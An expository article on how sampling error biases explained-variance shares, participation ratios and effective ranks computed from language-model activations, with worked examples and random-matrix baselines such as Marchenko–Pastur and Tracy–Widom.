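# How reliable are explained-variance and eigenvalue summaries of model activations?

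## From activations to eigenvalues: what is computed and what is claimed

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many measurements with a few weighted combinations of them. The first combination is the one that varies most across the data, the second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each combination is called a principal component, and its variance is called an eigenvalue. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the total variance that the component "explains".

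Interpretability researchers who apply PCA to language models typically collect a few dozen or a few hundred activation vectors. They then report, for example, that the first component explains a quarter of the variance, or that the first four explain 70%, and conclude that the model arranges emotions or personas along a main axis or in a low-dimensional space. The arithmetic is exact, but the conclusion is less certain because the eigenvalues of a finite sample come out unequal even when the measured quantities are unrelated. How strongly a given percentage supports the conclusion depends on what data went into the matrix and which summary the researcher computed from it.

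### From prompts to a data matrix

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. The architecture fixes the vector's length, which is 4,096 in the Llama 3 model that *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) examines. Most of the work discussed here uses the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

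A researcher runs n prompts, takes one activation vector from each (that of the last token, or an average over tokens) and stacks the vectors as rows in a table with n rows and p columns, one column per unit of the network. Most researchers process this table further. Some reduce each vector to a few probe readings. A probe is a function, usually linear, that turns the vector into one number meant to track something like honesty or fear. The table then has one column per probe.

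Other studies average activations into concept vectors, which are directions in activation space that stand for a concept, trait or role. Each vector is usually a mean over many prompts or a difference of two means. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token of each story, and subtracted the mean across all emotions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did something similar for 275 roles such as *editor*, *jester* and *ghost*, using five system prompts and 240 questions to get 1,200 responses per role. A second model judged whether each response played the role fully, somewhat or not at all, and the researchers made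 separate vectors for "fully" and "somewhat" wherever at least ten responses qualified. The number of responses behind each vector may therefore range from ten to more than a thousand.

### Centring and eigendecomposition

Centring the table X subtracts each column's mean from that column, so that the n points have their mean at the origin. Once X is centred, its covariance matrix is S = X′X/(n − 1), where X′ is X with rows and columns swapped. The diagonal of S contains the variance of each column, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of columns.

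Now take any direction a, meaning a list of p weights whose squares sum to one. The combined readings Xa have variance a′Sa. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the direction with the largest variance must satisfy

Sa = λa.

A direction with this property is an eigenvector of S, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by a′ gives a′Sa = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The p eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal of S, which is the total variance of the p columns. The explained-variance share of the first component is λ₁/(λ₁ + … + λₚ).

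If two readings each have variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The first component is proportional to the sum of the two readings and explains 75% of the variance. If the correlation is zero, both eigenvalues are 1 and the first component still explains 50%. With p readings, the first component always explains at least 1/p of the variance.

All this assumes that the covariance matrix S is known. In practice it has to be estimated from a sample, because nobody has the true distribution of a model's activations, as Feucht (2026) points out in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*. Feucht's toy example draws 800 points from a distribution with variances 0.9 and 3.5 and covariance −0.8, and the sample estimates are 0.95, 3.43 and −0.88. The first component's share of the variance works out to 84.7% for both matrices. Sampling error is small with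 800 observations of only two variables, but interpretability researchers often have more variables than observations.

### Ten probes and fifty prompts

Suppose a researcher records the readings of p = 10 probes on n = 50 prompts, so the ratio gamma = p/n is 0.2. The correlation matrix contains the 45 pairwise correlations between probes and has ones on its diagonal, so its ten eigenvalues sum to 10. If the probes measured unrelated things and the number of prompts were unlimited, every eigenvalue would be 1 and every component would explain 10% of the variance. With only 50 prompts, pure noise gives the first component nearly 20%, but a reader told that the first component explains 20% is likely to compare that figure with 10%.

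The choice between covariances and correlations can change explained variance considerably. Standardising centres each column and then divides it by its standard deviation, and the covariance matrix of standardised data is the correlation matrix. Suppose the ten probes are uncorrelated, and nine have a standard deviation of 1 while the tenth has a standard deviation of 3, perhaps only because someone trained it with different settings. The covariance matrix then has eigenvalues 9, 1, 1, …, 1, which sum to 18, so the first component, which consists only of the tenth probe, explains 50% of the variance. With the correlation matrix of the same data, every component explains 10%.

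The gap between covariance and correlation results is often much smaller. Jolliffe and Cadima give an example with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, all in the same units and with similar variances. Two components explain 95.5% of the variance in the covariance version and 93.7% in the correlation version. Jolliffe and Cadima recommend correlations where the units of each variable could change independently. This applies well to probes, because their scale usually depends on arbitrary choices in how someone built them. The raw units of one layer more plausibly share a common scale, and covariance is the usual choice for them. Papers do not always make clear which they used. Lu and colleagues write that they "standardized" their role vectors, but they describe subtracting the mean, so their explained-variance shares come from a covariance matrix.

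A few extreme rows can distort a covariance matrix, just as a high-variance column can. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million activation vectors of each type for *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They still discarded vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, because such outliers can inflate the variance along particular directions.

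### One spectrum, several summaries

The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order. Papers rarely print the whole spectrum. They report a number derived from it instead, and the numbers in use give different results for the same spectrum. For example, suppose the covariance matrix of six variables has the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. The eigenvalues sum to 10, so the first accounts for 40% of the variance, the second for 20%, and the other four for 10% each. The cumulative shares are 40%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%.

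| Summary | Calculation | Result | If all six were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first component | 4/10 | 40% | 16.7% |
| Components for 70% | 40 + 20 + 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Components for 90% | 40 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Participation ratio | 10²/(16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 100/24 | 4.17 | 6 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | exp of the entropy of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 5.00 | 6 |
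| Effective rank, from singular values | the same, after taking square roots | 5.76 | 6 |

The oldest of these practices is to count how many components are needed to explain a set share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% a common, if subjective, cut-off. Raising it to 90% increases the count in this example from three to five. A small change in an eigenvalue can also change the count. If the first eigenvalue were 3.9 instead of 4, three components would explain just under 70% of the variance, and the count would be four.

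The participation ratio (PR) does not require a threshold. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the PR equals D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the PR but raises the rank of the matrix, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue, by one. Because the PR squares the eigenvalues, it depends mostly on the large ones. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in neuroscience which found that if the PR is used as the number of leading components to keep, those components typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance. In the example, the first four components explain 80%.

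Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in *The Effective Rank* as a version of matrix rank that can take non-integer values. The calculation scales the spectrum to proportions q₁, q₂, … that sum to one, computes their entropy H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, and returns exp(H). Entropy is largest when the proportions are equal, so effective rank equals the number of values in the spectrum when they are all equal, and 1 when only one is nonzero. Del Giudice (2020) describes all such indices as measures of the number of orthogonal, equal-variance dimensions that would be equivalent to the original variables.

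The term "effective rank" refers to two different quantities. Roy and Vetterli's definition uses the singular values of the data matrix, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Other researchers normalise the eigenvalues themselves. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so the singular-value version is always at least as high. The example spectrum has an effective rank of 96% of the six available dimensions by singular values and 83% by eigenvalues, and a PR of 69%. Wang and colleagues use singular values when they report that residual-stream activations have an effective rank of around 90% of the full dimension, so their figure is not directly comparable with a PR from another paper.

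Methods also differ in centring and batching. Wang and colleagues centre their activations. The recipe in Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, has no centring step, and it computes the effective rank for each batch of tokens separately before averaging. Without centring, the mean activation acts as an extra component. If the mean has squared length 30 and is orthogonal to the other components, the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 30, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. The first share rises from 40% to 75% and the PR falls from 4.17 to 1.73, although the scatter of the data has not changed. Computing by batch also limits the effective rank to the number of tokens in the batch, since a matrix has no more nonzero singular values than rows.

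### Two kinds of small matrix

The matrices behind published percentages are mostly small, and they come in two kinds that look alike on the page.

One is the correlation matrix of p probe readings over n prompts, such as ten probes and fifty prompts. The prompts are the sample, so another fifty would give different correlations and different eigenvalues. The ten probes stay the same across repetitions, unless the claim is about probes in general, in which case they are also a selection.

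The other is the Gram matrix of k concept vectors, the k by k table of their inner products, or of their cosines if the researcher first scales each vector to length one. Here the rows of the data matrix X are the concepts and the columns are the units of the network, so n = k and p runs into the thousands. A hundred concept vectors from a layer with 4,096 units give gamma ≈ 41, some two hundred times the value for the ten probes. Jolliffe and Cadima set out the standard result that X′X and XX′ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the small Gram matrix contains the whole nonzero spectrum and PCA does not need the 4,096 by 4,096 covariance matrix. Centring removes one dimension, leaving at most k − 1 nonzero eigenvalues.

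Whether a share of variance is large depends on that ceiling on the number of components. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses six emotion vectors, which give at most five components. An even split would give each component 20%, so that is the lowest baseline for judging the paper's first component, which explains 30 to 46%. For the 171 vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues, an even split gives 0.6%, so their first component's 26% is much further above an even split than 30% is with six vectors.

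Both the concepts and the prompts behind a Gram matrix are samples. Someone chose the list of concepts, and each concept vector is estimated as a mean over a finite number of prompts. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) calculates the effect of this estimation error for vectors that are means of a token's activation over many contexts. If activations for the same token vary between contexts with variance σ² in each dimension, a mean over m contexts keeps noise of about σ²/m in every dimension, which adds roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue. For example, if seven concept vectors have the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and noise adds 1 to each value, the spectrum becomes 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2. The first share then drops from 40% to 31% and the PR rises from 4.17 to 5.12, so the variance looks more evenly spread across dimensions than it is.

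The size of this error can also differ between the models being compared. In the same work, σ² varied by a factor of 700 across training runs with different random seeds, and it was higher in better models. Having few rows introduces a second bias, which spreads the eigenvalues apart and so lowers the PR. Readers can't easily tell the sign or size of the net error from the reported number.

### Why a fully observed network still has sampling error

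A natural objection is that these concerns about sampling error don't apply to artificial networks. A neuroscientist records a few hundred neurons out of millions, through noisy electrodes, and has to account for the neurons that weren't recorded. An interpretability researcher can read every unit without measurement error, and the same prompt gives the same activations every time.

The bias comes from the rows. Chun and colleagues treat a table of activations as a random sample from a much larger table, whose rows are all possible inputs and whose columns are all possible neurons, and they correct the PR for each kind of sampling separately. On Llama 3 they had all 4,096 units but only 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the choice of columns made almost no difference, as the objection predicts, but correcting for the choice of rows mattered. When they kept one sentence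 in ten, the uncorrected PR was far too low, and correcting for rows alone worked as well as correcting for both.

The objection does hold for a narrower claim. If a researcher wants to describe only these 50 prompts, the eigenvalues are exact and there is nothing to estimate. But hardly anyone makes that claim. The statement "The model represents emotions mainly by valence" (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) is about the model, so it should also hold for a new set of stories.

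Xing and colleagues built the same six emotion vectors from seven collections of stories and images in three models. On an index where 1 means identical geometry, the median agreement was 0.99 between models given the same collection and 0.90 between collections given to the same model, so the stimuli made more difference than the model did. Their six emotions came from a closed list by the psychologist Paul Ekman, but most lists are open-ended. Lu and colleagues, for example, developed their list of 275 roles by iterating with a language model. When they repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance in Llama 3.3 70B fell from 19 to 7. Part of that drop may come from the method, since each trait vector was a difference between two means and each role vector was a single mean. Either way, the 19 depends on both the model and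 the list.

### What the numbers are meant to support

Authors use these summaries to support three claims, which they often conflate. The first is that one direction carries much more variance than any other (a dominant axis). Lu and colleagues claim this for the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. The second is that a few directions carry most of the variance, whether or not they share it evenly (a low-dimensional space). The third is that one underlying quantity drives all the measurements (a single shared factor). Overall size does this in the fossil teeth, where every measurement has a weight of the same sign on the first component.

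One spectrum can support some of these claims and not others. If every pair of the ten probes has a true correlation of 0.3, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 and the other nine are 0.7 each. The first component explains 37% of the variance, more than five times as much as any other, and all ten probes load on it equally, so "a dominant axis" and "a shared factor" are both fair descriptions. But the space is not low-dimensional by any of the usual counts, since reaching 70% of the variance takes six of the ten components, reaching 90% takes nine, and the PR is 5.5.

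## Why small samples make the first component look too large

In the example of ten correlated probes, the first component's 37% share is calculated from the true correlations. A researcher with 50 prompts can only estimate those correlations, and the first eigenvalue of an estimated correlation matrix is too large on average. The error can be negligible when one direction dominates the true spectrum, but it can double the first component's share when none does.

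### A maximum over directions also fits the noise

Let ℓ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix S, which is the largest variance a′Sa in any direction a. Let Σ be the true covariance matrix, λ₁ its largest eigenvalue and a₁ the direction that goes with it. Then

ℓ₁ = max a′Sa ≥ a₁′Sa₁,

E[ℓ₁] ≥ E[a₁′Sa₁] = a₁′Σa₁ = λ₁.

The first line holds because the best direction in the sample does at least as well as any direction fixed in advance, including the true one. The second line follows by averaging over repeated samples, since S equals Σ on average. The result is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. Similarly, the highest mark in an exam tends to overstate the ability of the student who got it, because the top scorer is likely to have been lucky as well as able.

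The smallest sample eigenvalue is a minimum over directions, so it comes out too small. The total variance is right on average, so the later eigenvalues are underestimated by as much as the leading ones are overestimated. Sheena (2011), in *Modified estimator of the contribution rates of population eigenvalues*, notes that for any m, the sum of the first m sample eigenvalues is on average at least as large as the sum of the first m true ones. Statements such as "four components explain 70% of the variance" therefore tend to be too high, as do statements about the first component alone.

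Jensen's inequality concerns averages, so a particular sample can still give an ℓ₁ below λ₁. *On the overestimation of the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix* (2017) proves that, for normally distributed data and under some further assumptions, the probability of an overestimate approaches 1 as the number of variables grows.

### Two unrelated variables

In the smallest case, two variables with correlation r, the correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r. The first component has the larger eigenvalue, so its share of the variance is (1 + |r|)/2.

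If two variables are unrelated, the first component's true share of the variance is 50%. The sample correlation r averages zero, but |r| averages more than zero because it is never negative. For 20 observations of two independent, normally distributed variables, |r| averages 0.185 and the first component's share averages 59%. In one sample out of twenty, |r| exceeds 0.44 and the share exceeds 72%. The excess shrinks slowly because the average of |r| is roughly 0.8/√n. The share still averages 54% with 100 observations, and it takes about 1,600 to bring the average down to 51%.

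If the true correlation is 0.5, the true share is 75%. Samples of 20 still give correlations that vary widely, but nearly all of them are positive, so taking the absolute value changes almost nothing. The errors in r mostly cancel over repeated samples, and the average share stays close to 75%. The first component is nearly always the sum of the two variables. With unrelated variables, it is the sum in half the samples and the difference in the other half, and the share is biased upward because the first component is whichever varied more in that sample.

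### How a gap between eigenvalues limits the bias

In 1956 the statistician D. N. Lawley worked out the size of the bias for covariance matrices whose eigenvalues are well separated. For normally distributed data,

E[ℓᵢ] ≈ λᵢ + (λᵢ/n) × Σ λⱼ/(λᵢ − λⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other eigenvalues and the remaining error is of order 1/n². (Strictly, n here is the number of observations minus one.) *Source Enumeration via RMT Estimator Based on Linear Shrinkage Estimation* (2020), which applies the formula to counting signal sources from few samples, attributes the bias to an interaction among the eigenvalues.

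The true first component and the true jth component are uncorrelated, but in a finite sample they have some accidental covariance c, which averages zero and whose square averages λ₁λⱼ/n. Tilting the first direction slightly towards the jth picks up extra variance of about c²/(λ₁ − λⱼ). On average, then, each of the other components adds λ₁λⱼ/[n(λ₁ − λⱼ)] to the first eigenvalue, and summing these contributions gives Lawley's formula. The jth eigenvalue loses what the first one gains, so the total stays the same to this order, as *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests* (2025) also points out.

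For ten variables with a common correlation of 0.3, the true first eigenvalue is 3.7 and the other nine are each 0.7. With n = 50, each of the nine raises the expected first sample eigenvalue by 3.7 × 0.7/(50 × 3) ≈ 0.017. Together they raise it by 0.155, to 3.86, which increases the first component's share of the variance from 37% to about 39%.

Two refinements make the shift smaller. First, the share is a ratio, and in a sample with a large first eigenvalue the total tends to be large too. Sheena's expansion for the share accounts for this and gives 38.3%. Second, Lawley's formula is for covariance matrices, whereas probe readings usually go into a correlation matrix. Standardising each column by its own sample standard deviation removes some of the accidental variation, and the equivalent calculation for the correlation matrix gives about 37.5%. A reported share of 38% for data like these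 doesn't need correcting.

By contrast, for ten unrelated probes on the same 50 prompts, the first component's true share is 10%, but its sample share is nearly 20%. Sheena's simulations show how the bias changes between these extremes. Each row of the table averages 10,000 simulated samples of ten variables with 30 degrees of freedom (31 observations). The nine true eigenvalues after the first are equal in every row.

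| True share of first component | Average share in samples | Excess in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no signal) | 21.6% | 11.6 |
| 20% | 25.0% | 5.0 |
| 40% | 41.9% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 60.5% | 0.5 |

With ten variables and 31 observations, the first component's measured share differs by only 3.4 percentage points on average between data where its true share is 20% and data where all components have equal shares of 10%. A measured share in the low twenties is therefore very weak evidence of the true share, while a measured share of 42% is close to the true value.

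Lawley's formula reproduces the rows with a signal fairly well but becomes unreliable as the gap between the first eigenvalue and the others shrinks. For a true first share of 12%, it predicts an average reading of 28%, higher than the simulated average for a true share of 20%. When the eigenvalues are equal, it divides by zero. The derivation assumes that the accidental covariance c is small compared with the gap λ₁ − λⱼ. When the gap is zero, the first eigenvalue rises in proportion to |c| instead of c², and so to 1/√n instead of 1/n, as it does for two unrelated variables. Random matrix theory covers this case with a different result, the bulk edge.

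Subtracting Lawley's bias from the sample eigenvalues is therefore not a safe general remedy. Ledoit and Wolf compared this correction with other methods in *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) and found that it can put the eigenvalues in the wrong order, so they had to smooth the results into a descending sequence. They also note that Lawley designed the correction to reduce finite-sample bias, not necessarily for problems where p and n are both large.

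### Several equal signals can look like one dominant axis

Small samples can also make the first component look too large when the signal is real but its eigenvalues are close. In another of Sheena's simulations, five components each have a true share of 19.8% and the remaining five have 0.2% each. The average sample shares of the first five are 32.8%, 24.5%, 18.7%, 13.9% and 9.4%. The sample clearly shows that the data are five-dimensional, since the other five shares stay near zero. But the first component appears to carry more than three times the variance of the fifth, although their true shares are equal. An interpretability paper could therefore correctly report that activations occupy a low-dimensional space but wrongly conclude that the space has a main axis.

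The same distortion makes counts of components too low. Sheena took a similar spectrum, with five eigenvalues of 19 and five of 1, and asked how many components are needed to explain 80% of the variance. The correct answer is five, because the first four explain 76%. Of 10,000 samples, 9,895 gave four, 104 gave three, and one gave five.

Sheena multiplies the sample shares by fixed factors that lower the leading shares and raise the last ones. For ten variables and 30 degrees of freedom, one version multiplies the first share by 30/37, or 0.81. This version gives the correct count of five components in 9,991 of the 10,000 samples, but it overcounts when one component dominates. When the true first share is 91%, one component is enough to reach 80%, and the uncorrected shares give that count almost every time. The correction lowers the first share to about 74%, and the count is then most often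 six. The bias depends on the gaps between eigenvalues, so a correction that depends only on p and n cannot suit both spectra.

### What few prompts do to the participation ratio

If sample eigenvalues are more unequal than the true ones, the participation ratio (PR) must come out too low. Here a simple approximation exists. Chun and colleagues show that

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/n + 1/p + 1/PR(true).

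They compare this to electrical resistors in parallel, whose combined resistance is always lower than the smallest single resistance. Likewise, a measured PR can never exceed the number of prompts, however many dimensions the activations occupy.

The 1/n term comes from comparing each prompt with itself. One can compute the PR from the Gram matrix of the n activation vectors, whose squared eigenvalues have the same sum as its squared entries. Suppose that the vectors all have length one and that their true mean is zero. The n diagonal entries are then all 1. The other n(n − 1) entries are inner products between different prompts, and their squares average 1/PR(true). Since the eigenvalues sum to n,

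1/PR(measured) ≈ [n + n(n − 1)/PR(true)]/n² ≈ 1/n + 1/PR(true).

The derivation in Chun and colleagues assumes that the rows of the full table have equal lengths, that its columns do too, and that n, p and the true PR are all large. Unequal lengths increase the bias. The first term becomes 1/(nψ), where ψ is the square of the mean squared length, divided by the mean fourth power of the length. If half the prompts produced vectors of negligible length, ψ would be 0.5 and 48 prompts would count as 24.

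The 1/p term arises in the same way from the columns, and it applies only if the recorded units are a sample from a larger population. In four sets of recordings from the visual areas of mice, macaques and humans, Chun and colleagues found that the uncorrected PR depended on the number of recorded units as well as the number of images shown. The term drops out if the data include all 4,096 units of a Llama 3 layer, and at 1/4,096 it would hardly matter even if it applied. With ten probes, the term is needed only if the claim is about all the probes someone might have trained, rather than these particular ten. In that case, it would dominate the other terms because p is only 10.

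The table gives the measured PR when only the prompts are sampled. The first column of readings corresponds to a tenth of the 483 sentences in the Llama 3 data that Chun and colleagues used, and the second corresponds to all 483.

| True PR | 48 sentences | 483 sentences | 15,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 45 | 50 |
| 100 | 32 | 83 | 99 |
| 200 | 39 | 141 | 197 |

With 48 sentences, a true PR of 100 gives a measured PR of about 32, so a researcher would miss two-thirds of the dimensions. Doubling the true PR to 200 raises the measured PR only to 39, so two layers or models whose true PRs differ by a factor of two could look almost the same.

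The PR can still be more robust than the first share when p is small. For ten unrelated probes and 50 prompts, the average PR is about 8.5 instead of 10, whereas the first share nearly doubles. The PR changes less because it depends on the average squared correlation over all 45 pairs of probes, while the first eigenvalue is the variance of the one combination of probes that chance correlations inflate most.

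### Correcting the participation ratio

Solving the approximate law for the true PR magnifies small errors when there are few prompts. With 48 sentences, a measured PR of 30 implies a true PR of 80, and a measured PR of 35 implies 129. This method also assumes that the activation vectors have equal lengths. Chun and colleagues instead remove the self-comparisons from the calculation, which requires only that the rows be independent draws. Their correction for the choice of prompts works as follows, where Gᵢⱼ is the inner product of the activation vectors of prompts i and j.

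1. Write the PR as a ratio A/B, where A is the squared sum of the eigenvalues and B is the sum of their squares. Both can be expressed as averages of products of Gram entries.

2. Allow for centring. Subtracting the mean activation brings in products that involve a third and a fourth prompt, so that

   A = avg(GᵢᵢGⱼⱼ) − 2 avg(GᵢᵢGⱼₗ) + avg(GᵢⱼGₗᵣ),

   B = avg(Gᵢⱼ²) − 2 avg(GᵢⱼGⱼₗ) + avg(GᵢⱼGₗᵣ).

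3. Take each average only over sets of prompts in which i, j, l and r are all different. The ordinary PR uses the same expressions but lets the indices coincide, so a prompt can meet itself. Once the indices differ, the independence of the prompts makes each average correct in expectation.

4. Compute these restricted sums from ordinary ones, which are much faster on a computer. For two indices, subtract the terms where they are equal. For three, subtract the three sums in which a pair coincides and add back twice the sum in which all three do. Four indices need a longer expression of the same kind.

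5. Divide A by B.

In the simplified example with vectors of length one and a true PR of 100, step 3 discards the 48 diagonal entries, which all equal 1. The remaining squared inner products average 0.01, so the estimate is 1/0.01 = 100. The method needs at least four prompts. Applying the same restriction to pairs of columns also corrects for the choice of units. Chun and colleagues also have a version for noisy measurements, which multiplies readings from two independent trials.

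The corrected estimate still has a small bias, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Their analysis shows that, for vectors of equal length, the ordinary PR has an additional error of about −PR(PR − 1)/n, which the correction removes. This error grows with the square of the true PR, so in a small sample it is largest for high-dimensional activations. The corrected estimate varies somewhat more from one sample to the next than the ordinary PR does.

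Chun and colleagues first tested the estimator on artificial data. They drew a random 50-dimensional vector for every row and every column of a table, filled each cell with the inner product of its row and column vectors, and added a little noise. The true PR was 50. They varied the number of rows with 100 columns, then the number of columns with 200 rows. The corrected estimate recovered the true PR over wide ranges, but was slightly biased when there were very few rows or columns. Because rows and columns are both samples here, both terms of the approximate law apply, and for 200 rows and 100 columns it gives an uncorrected PR of only 29.

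Nobody knows the true participation ratio (PR) of Llama 3's activations, so the researchers tested whether small samples gave the same estimate as large ones. They used sentences from FLORES+, a collection of translations, in languages ranging from English and French to Korean and Kazakh. They took the last token of each sentence, computed the PR of the final layer separately for each language, and averaged the results, repeating this for 50 random draws at each sample size. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as the number of sentences fell. This is good evidence that the correction works for real activations, but all the samples came from the same 483 sentences, so the test doesn't show whether another kind of text would give the same PR.

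They also compared layers using a tenth of the sentences. Despite its bias, the uncorrected PR still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The corrected PR showed finer differences between layers that the uncorrected PR had flattened. The approximate law predicts both results. With a fixed number of prompts, the uncorrected PR rises whenever the true PR does, so layers usually keep their order, but the differences between them shrink.

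### What a stable training curve says about sample size

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) follows two summaries through the training of the OLMo and Pythia families of open models. RankMe is the effective rank computed from eigenvalues. Alpha-ReQ is the exponent α in a fitted curve where the ith eigenvalue is proportional to i^−α, so a larger value means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. RankMe drops early in training, then grows two- to threefold, and later falls again. The paper describes these trends as stable across sample counts and sequence lengths.

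The sample-count check behind that statement covers training checkpoints of one model, OLMo-2 1B. Li and colleagues recomputed both summaries with different numbers of sequences and found the same three phases each time. This supports their claim about the order of events in training, but it is much weaker evidence about RankMe's value at any one checkpoint. A bias can lower the whole curve without changing where it rises and falls, as it did across the layers of Llama 3.

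The check also gives little reassurance about the sample sizes common in interpretability. The main analysis used 15,000 sequences, and Li and colleagues list the need for about 10,000 samples as a limitation of their method. With 48 centred activation vectors, RankMe could not exceed 47 for any model. The correction for the PR does not carry over directly either. It works because A and B are sums of products of inner products, so the self-comparisons can be deleted, whereas entropy depends on the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Anyone comparing the effective ranks of two models should at least use the same large number of prompts for both and check that the values, not only their order, stop changing as prompts are added.

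## What pure noise looks like, and how strong a signal must be

Lawley's formula for the bias fails when the true eigenvalues are equal, which is the case a researcher needs as a baseline. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large tables of random numbers, applies to this case. It describes the whole spectrum of pure noise, how much the largest eigenvalue of that noise varies between samples, and how strong a real direction must be before it can be distinguished from noise.

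### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose that every entry of an n by p table is an independent random number with mean zero and the same variance σ². In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out what happens to the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix when n and p both grow while gamma = p/n (γ in formulas) stays fixed. Each eigenvalue remains random, but the histogram of all of them settles into a fixed curve. The curve runs from

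a = σ²(1 − √γ)² to b = σ²(1 + √γ)²,

and its height at x is √((b − x)(x − a))/(2πγσ²x). The upper end, b, is the bulk edge. If p exceeds n, the matrix also has p − n zero eigenvalues, and the nonzero ones fill the same interval.

For ten standardised probes and 50 prompts, γ is 0.2 and σ² is 1. The noise eigenvalues then range from about 0.31 to 2.09, although every true eigenvalue is 1. The eigenvalues sum to 10, so one at the upper edge accounts for 21% of the variance.

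The spread comes from accidental correlations. The sample correlation between two unrelated columns averages zero, but its square averages about 1/n. Each row of the correlation matrix contains p − 1 of these correlations, and together they raise the average squared eigenvalue from 1 to about 1 + p/n. The average eigenvalue is still 1, so the variance of the eigenvalues is about p/n, or γ. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) outlines a proof of the law that repeats this calculation for the average cube, the average fourth power and so on. Together, these averages determine the curve.

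Dividing the edge by p gives the share of variance at the edge, (1/√p + 1/√n)². Swapping p and n leaves this unchanged, so it applies to both the covariance matrix and the Gram matrix of the same data.

| Variables p | Observations n | γ | Nonzero noise eigenvalues | Share at the bulk edge | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.31 to 2.09 | 20.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.60 to 1.50 | 15.0% | 10% |
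| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 12.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 4.0% | 1% |
| 4,096 | 200 | 20.5 | 12.4 to 30.5 | 0.75% | 0.5% |

With ten probes and a thousand prompts, the edge is still two percentage points above an even split of the variance. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, gives a more extreme example from a single random draw of ten observations of ten unrelated variables. The eigenvalues ranged from 0.003 to 3.07, and the first component explained 41% of the variance even though the data had no structure. The law puts the edge at 40% for a ten-by-ten table.

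The law describes proportions of eigenvalues, so a few could lie far outside the interval without changing the histogram. By a separate theorem, the largest noise eigenvalue also converges to the interval's upper edge. According to Johnstone, this convergence holds exactly when the entries have mean zero and a finite fourth moment, which rules out distributions with very heavy tails. Both results require independent entries with equal variances, but the data need not be normally distributed.

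### How much the largest noise eigenvalue varies

The edge is a limit for large matrices, not a significance threshold. To say how surprising an eigenvalue of 2.2 would be for ten probes, a researcher needs the distribution of the largest noise eigenvalue at that size. Johnstone proved that, for normally distributed noise with variance 1, this eigenvalue approximately follows a known curve, the Tracy–Widom law of order 1, once it has been centred and scaled. Johnstone's eigenvalues are not divided by n. In the divided form, which *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)* also uses, the centre and scale are

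μ = (√(n − 1) + √p)²/n,

s = (√(n − 1) + √p)/n × (1/√(n − 1) + 1/√p)^(1/3).

The quantity (ℓ₁ − μ)/s then has a mean of about −1.21 and a standard deviation of about 1.27. Its 95th percentile is 0.98 and its 99th is 2.02. If p exceeds n, p and n swap places inside the brackets.

Subtracting the column means uses up one observation, so for 50 prompts the calculation uses n = 49:

1. The centre μ is (√48 + √10)²/49 = 2.08.
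2. The scale s is 0.16.
3. The average largest eigenvalue is 2.08 − 1.21 × 0.16 = 1.89, a share of 19%.
4. The 95th percentile is 2.08 + 0.98 × 0.16 = 2.23, a share of 22%.
5. The 99th percentile is 2.40, a share of 24%.

A first component that explains 20% of the variance for ten probes and 50 prompts is therefore an ordinary result for noise. For ten variables with 30 degrees of freedom, the same method gives an average of 21.6%, which matches the average from Sheena's 10,000 simulated samples with no signal.

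The approximation works even in small tables. Johnstone simulated 10,000 noise samples at each of several sizes. With ten variables and 40 observations, 96.1% of the samples fell below the theoretical 95th percentile and 99.3% fell below the 99th. With five variables and five observations, the figures were 94.8% and 98.8%.

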